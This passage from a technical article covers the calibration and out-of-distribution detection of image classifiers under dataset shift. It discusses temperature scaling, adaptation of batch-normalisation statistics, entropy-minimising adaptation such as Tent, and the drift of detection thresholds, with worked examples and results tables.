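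In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image encoders, recalibration also cut ECE by 54% to 77% and left AUROC almost unchanged. This AUROC appears to measure how well the predictions separate diagnoses, not how well they detect out-of-distribution images, but it barely changes for a similar reason. Corruption can also damage calibration alone. Two encoders still separated the classes well on corrupted photographs of skin lesions, but their ECE rose by about 0.1.

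A classifier cannot be calibrated on inputs from new classes. Every CIFAR-10 label is wrong for a house number, so a calibrated CIFAR-10 classifier would need a confidence of zero, but the largest of ten probabilities that sum to one is at least 0.1.

### Temperature scaling can reorder images

Temperature scaling, the most common fix for miscalibration, divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax. The operator chooses the $T$ that makes the correct labels of held-out images most probable. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

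With two classes, the top probability depends only on the gap $g$ between the logits:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

This rises with $g$ for every $T$, so the temperature can't change which of two images has the higher confidence. Entropy falls as $p_{\max}$ rises, so its ranking is fixed too. With more classes, each has its own gap $g_k$ below the top logit, and

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_k e^{-g_k/T}}$$

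A higher temperature gives more weight to classes whose logits are far below the top one, relative to classes whose logits are close to it, which can reverse the ranking of two images by confidence. In the earlier ODIN example, the dog photograph had logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for eight other classes, and the foreign image had one logit of 5 and nine of 0.

| | Confidence, $T = 1$ | Confidence, $T = 2$ | Entropy, $T = 1$ | Entropy, $T = 2$ |
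|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Foreign image | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 1.62 |

Both scores wrongly rank the foreign image as more familiar at $T = 1$, and both rank the images correctly at $T = 2$. Other logits could produce the opposite change. The operator picks $T$ to match confidence with accuracy on familiar images, so any benefit for detection is accidental. ODIN's temperature of 1,000 would calibrate confidence very poorly. Changing $T$ doesn't affect scores from BN statistics, because the network computes its activations before the logits are divided by $T$.

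### Confidence and accuracy under corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of how calibration holds up under shift. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then tested both on 16 types of image corruption at five intensities. The methods included the plain softmax, temperature scaling fitted on clean images, an ensemble of ten networks, and dropout, which switches off random units at test time and averages many predictions. They also tested stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights, and versions of it and of dropout that save computation by randomising only the last layer.

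Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as corruption increased. The table gives ECE at the median and 75th percentile of the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
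| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped on these images, but calibration was still poor under heavy corruption because the same temperature is used for every condition. Suppose a two-class network has a typical logit gap of 4 on clean images, which gives 98% confidence, and an accuracy of 90%. A temperature of 1.82 lowers the confidence to 90%. Noise then narrows the gap to 3 and cuts accuracy to 70%. The scaled confidence is now 84%, better than the unscaled 95% but still 14 points too high. The noisy images would have needed a temperature of 3.54, which can't be inferred from the clean validation images.

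Temperature scaling worsened calibration in one case, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 on a dataset of advertisement clicks with randomly scrambled features.

Ensembles were the most robust overall, and about five members gave most of the gain. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain this, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. Results on easy data did not reliably predict results on other data. Variational inference was the most robust method on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet.

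They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, where temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method. A temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of CIFAR-10 images, so this result doesn't necessarily mean better detection. The comparison used histograms of entropy rather than AUROC, so it doesn't show which method best separates the two datasets.

### Newer networks start out underconfident

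The overconfidence seen in 2019 is no longer universal. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared ResNet, Swin and an early vision transformer with three newer networks: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. The newer networks were underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the early vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038).

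Corruption improved the newer networks' calibration. It lowers accuracy more than confidence, which widens the gap between the two in an overconfident network but narrows it in an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test set, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

Temperature scaling can undo this accidental benefit, even though it cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016. For an underconfident network, the fitted temperature should be below 1, which raises confidence on every image, including corrupted ones whose confidence was about right. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-C by 0.018 at the fourth severity level and by 0.034 at the fifth.

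These results may not extend far. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin images, calibration error rose with classification error, as in the older studies. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from training, particularly pre-training on huge numbers of similar images, and not from the architecture. The three newer networks also use layer normalisation, so they have no running statistics for a BN-based detector to use. An operator with such a detector is therefore probably using an older, overconfident kind of network.

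In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on natural shifts, such as a new mammography scanner or a different hospital's tissue staining, instead of artificial corruption. For single networks, the most effective change was to add unrelated images from the Textures dataset to the calibration set. About one Textures image for every ten familiar ones worked well. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate calibrator designed for shifts, even on medical images that look nothing like Textures.

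Adding the foreign images often worsened calibration on familiar images, presumably because they raise the temperature, which lowers confidence everywhere. For ensembles, they often worsened calibration under shift too, and calibrating each member on familiar images before averaging worked better. Networks fine-tuned from large pre-trained models were better calibrated under shift whichever calibrator the researchers used.

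Temperature scaling still has unpredictable effects on calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, it lowered ECE by as much as 0.066 and raised it by as much as 0.058, depending on the model and the test condition.

### Replacing the stored statistics

Recalibration changes only the output. Another approach corrects the activations, on the theory that corruption pushes them outside the range that later layers received in training. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) leave all the weights unchanged and standardise each channel with the mean and variance of the current test batch instead of the running statistics. This requires no labels or retraining.

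Schneider and colleagues blend the two sources. If $\mu_s$ is the stored mean and $\mu_t$ the mean of a test batch of $n$ images, the layer uses

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

and blends the variances in the same way. $N$ acts as the number of imaginary training images in the batch. With $N = 0$ the layer ignores the stored values, and with a very large $N$ it ignores the batch. For batches of fewer than 32 images, they suggest an $N$ between 8 and 128.

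The table shows the effect on a standard ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet-C. Mean corruption error (mCE) divides the network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network, so lower is better. The row for 32 images comes from *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, and the other rows come from Schneider and colleagues.

| Images in the test batch | Statistics used | Accuracy | mCE |
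|---|---|---|---|
| – | Stored | 39.2% | 76.7% |
| 1 | Blended | – | 71.4% |
| 8 | Blended | 48.6% | 65.0% |
| 32 | Test batch | 48.7% | 64.9% |
| 50,000 | Test batch | 50.7% | 62.2% |

Without blending, batch statistics outperform the stored statistics once the batch has about eight images. Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.3% with their own ResNet-50 and found little further benefit beyond 100 images per batch. They also saved the statistics from the first batch of each corrupted set and reused them for the rest, with very little loss in performance. The statistics therefore need to suit the current conditions but don't have to come from the images being classified.

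Calibration on ImageNet-C also improved for single networks. Confidence fell slightly, and accuracy at any given level of confidence rose. For ensembles, ECE got worse, although their accuracy and Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) were the best of all. Nado and colleagues suspect that ECE got worse because of the way it bins confidence.

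Most of the correction happens early in the network. Benz and colleagues updated the statistics in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 one third of the layers at a time. Updating the first third raised accuracy on corrupted images from 74.0% to 83.7%, slightly higher than updating all the layers did, while updating the last third raised it only to 74.5%. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which noise quadruples the output variance of a filter that compares neighbouring pixels. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, updating only the variances gave 79.3% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for updating both means and variances. But on ImageNet, updating either statistic alone did worse than leaving both unchanged.

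### When new statistics do harm

The averages hide losses on particular corruptions. These are accuracies for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 at medium severity, with new statistics from 32 images.

| Corruption | Stored statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% |
| Glass blur | 51.2% | 62.5% |
| Snow | 76.7% | 70.4% |
| JPEG compression | 76.1% | 68.8% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% |

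Adaptation hurts accuracy where the network was already doing fairly well. A small batch gives noisy estimates, so replacing the stored values is worthwhile only if they are badly wrong. On ImageNet-V2, where the stored statistics still fit, Nado and colleagues found that adaptation lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%, although it improved ECE from 0.085 to 0.065.

Pre-training on very large datasets can also remove the benefit of updating the batch-norm statistics. For a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, Schneider and colleagues cut mCE from 66.6% to 56.7%. After pre-training on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same network's mCE fell only from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger network's rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.

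The method also assumes that the images in a batch share one shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, updating the statistics lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues still found better calibration with 19 corruptions mixed together. A batch from a single class should cause a different problem. If a channel averages +1 for trucks and −1 for frogs, normalising 64 trucks by their own mean subtracts the signal that distinguishes them from frogs.

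### Why adaptation hides the shift

All three adaptation studies measured accuracy, calibration or both, but none measured how well the adapted classifier recognises new classes. For detectors that compare activations with BN statistics, the definition of batch normalisation gives part of the answer. Subtracting the batch's own mean always leaves a mean of 0, and dividing by its own standard deviation leaves a variance of 1 (ignoring $\epsilon$), as in the first section's house-number example. A detector that measures how far a batch's mean and variance are from 0 and 1 will therefore measure no difference, whether the batch contains clean images of cats, foggy images of cats or house numbers.

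Blending leaves a fraction of the signal. The remaining departure is

$$\frac{\mu_t - \bar\mu}{\bar\sigma} = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\mu_t - \mu_s}{\bar\sigma}$$

In the house-number example, the running mean was 2, the running variance 4 and the batch average 8. With $N = 16$ and a batch of 64 house numbers whose variance is also 4, the blended mean is 6.8, and the batch average's distance from the mean shrinks from 3 standard deviations to 0.6.

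Individual images can still differ from the rest of their batch, but the detector then flags whichever kind of image is rare in that batch. Suppose familiar images average 0 in a channel and foreign images average 3, each group with a standard deviation of 1. Normalising with the mixed batch's statistics gives these group averages:

| Foreign share of the batch | Familiar images | Foreign images |
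|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | −0.27 | 1.86 |
| 1 in 2 | −0.83 | 0.83 |
| 7 in 8 | −1.86 | 0.27 |

When most of the batch is foreign, a squared deviation such as DMS flags the familiar images.

For entropy, the direction of the effect is less clear. Pulling foreign activations back into the training range might make the network more confident about them, or it might remove the extreme values that caused false confidence. In Sun and colleagues' ReAct experiment, foreign images normalised by their own statistics became easier to detect with the energy score, which offers some support for the second possibility.

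### Detecting first, then adapting

A detector must therefore compare the images with the old statistics before adaptation replaces them. Doing this layer by layer during an adapted pass isn't enough. Once the first BN layer has adapted, the second receives corrected activations, and its departure from the stored values looks smaller than it should. Detection needs its own complete pass in evaluation mode. One workable order is this:

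1. Keep a permanent copy of the running statistics from training.
2. Run the batch with that copy, and record the channel deviations and the entropy of each image.
3. Set aside images that look foreign individually, so that they don't affect the new statistics.
4. If the remaining images share a shift, check a few of them to see whether the classes are still familiar.
5. If they are, compute blended statistics from those images and run them again to get the predictions.

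None of the three studies tests this procedure. It roughly doubles the computation on batches that need adapting. Step 4 needs a person's judgement or other outside evidence, because fog and a new class can both move channel means. The permanent copy is small (9,600 numbers for ResNet-18), but the detector needs it. If the layer instead updated its running mean after every batch with $\alpha = 0.1$, ten batches of house numbers would move it from 2 to 5.9, and the detector would gradually stop flagging them.

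The deviations from the first pass also indicate how much damage a shift has done. Schneider and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the stored and the new statistics. For two normal distributions, its square is

$$(\mu_t - \mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_t - \sigma_s)^2$$

Dividing this distance by the stored variance gives a batch version of DMS plus DSS for one channel. The distance, averaged over the layers, correlated well with the error rate on ImageNet-C before and after adaptation. A straight line fitted to one type of corruption predicted accuracy on that type to within 1 or 2 points on average. When the line was fitted to another corruption in the same family, such as a different kind of blur, the predictions were off by 5 to 15 points. An operator could therefore use the distance as a rough warning without labels.

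### Adaptation that minimises entropy

Tent, a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, normalises with the test batch's statistics and then adjusts each BN layer's learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ by gradient descent to reduce the average entropy of the predictions. The idea is that confident predictions are more often correct, so making the network more confident on the new images may also make it more accurate.

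This weakens entropy as an alarm, because the optimiser directly reduces the quantity that the detector watches. The method has no labels, so it can't tell a justified gain in confidence from an unjustified one. For two classes with logit gap $g$ and top probability $p$, the slope of entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dg} = -g\,p\,(1-p)$$

The gradient of entropy with respect to the logit gap has a size of 0.20 at a gap of 1 but only 0.03 at a gap of 5. It is therefore largest for fairly uncertain images, which are the ones an entropy detector should flag. If an update widens an out-of-distribution image's gap from 1 to 2, its entropy drops from 0.58 to 0.37 nats. An in-distribution image with a gap of 5 has almost no entropy to lose, so the difference in entropy between the two images shrinks.

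The same order of operations helps here, as long as the operator also saves the original $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and computes entropy with them. BATS also needs the original values to set its clipping ranges, because Tent's updated values no longer describe the training activations.

### Threshold drift

Even without adaptation, a threshold goes out of date when conditions change. Suppose the scores of familiar images are normally distributed and the operator sets the threshold to flag 5% of these images. Rain or a new camera then changes the scores without changing the classes.

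| Harmless change in the scores | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Mean rises by half a standard deviation | 13% |
| Mean rises by one standard deviation | 26% |
| Spread grows by half | 14% |
| Mean falls by half a standard deviation | 1.6% |

The same calculation applies to entropy, energy and DMS, although each reacts to different changes. A fall in the scores is also a problem, because the detector will probably miss more foreign images. Testing in batches makes the problem worse. If each image's score rises by half a standard deviation, the average over 16 independent images rises by two of its own standard deviations, and the false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 64%. MaSF's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it assumes that new familiar images come from the same distribution as the validation images.

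*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports results for conformal prediction, which outputs every label whose score passes a threshold. With a threshold set on clean ImageNet photographs, the share of ImageNet-C images for which no label passed ranged from 6% under moderate brightness changes to 76% under severe contrast loss. These empty sets arise in the same way as OOD alarms, from applying a fixed threshold to shifted scores. They are also an unreliable sign of error. Under severe elastic distortion, the sets missed the correct label for 74% of images, but only 16% of the sets were empty.

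The operator can reset the threshold using recent images, but only if those images are known to be familiar. Suppose 10% of the recent stream is foreign and gets the highest scores. A new threshold that flags the top 5% of the stream would produce no false alarms and miss half of the foreign images. If the detector uses the outputs of a classifier that adapts its BN statistics, the operator must also set the threshold with adaptation on and with the same batch size, because normalising by a small batch changes the scores of clean images too.
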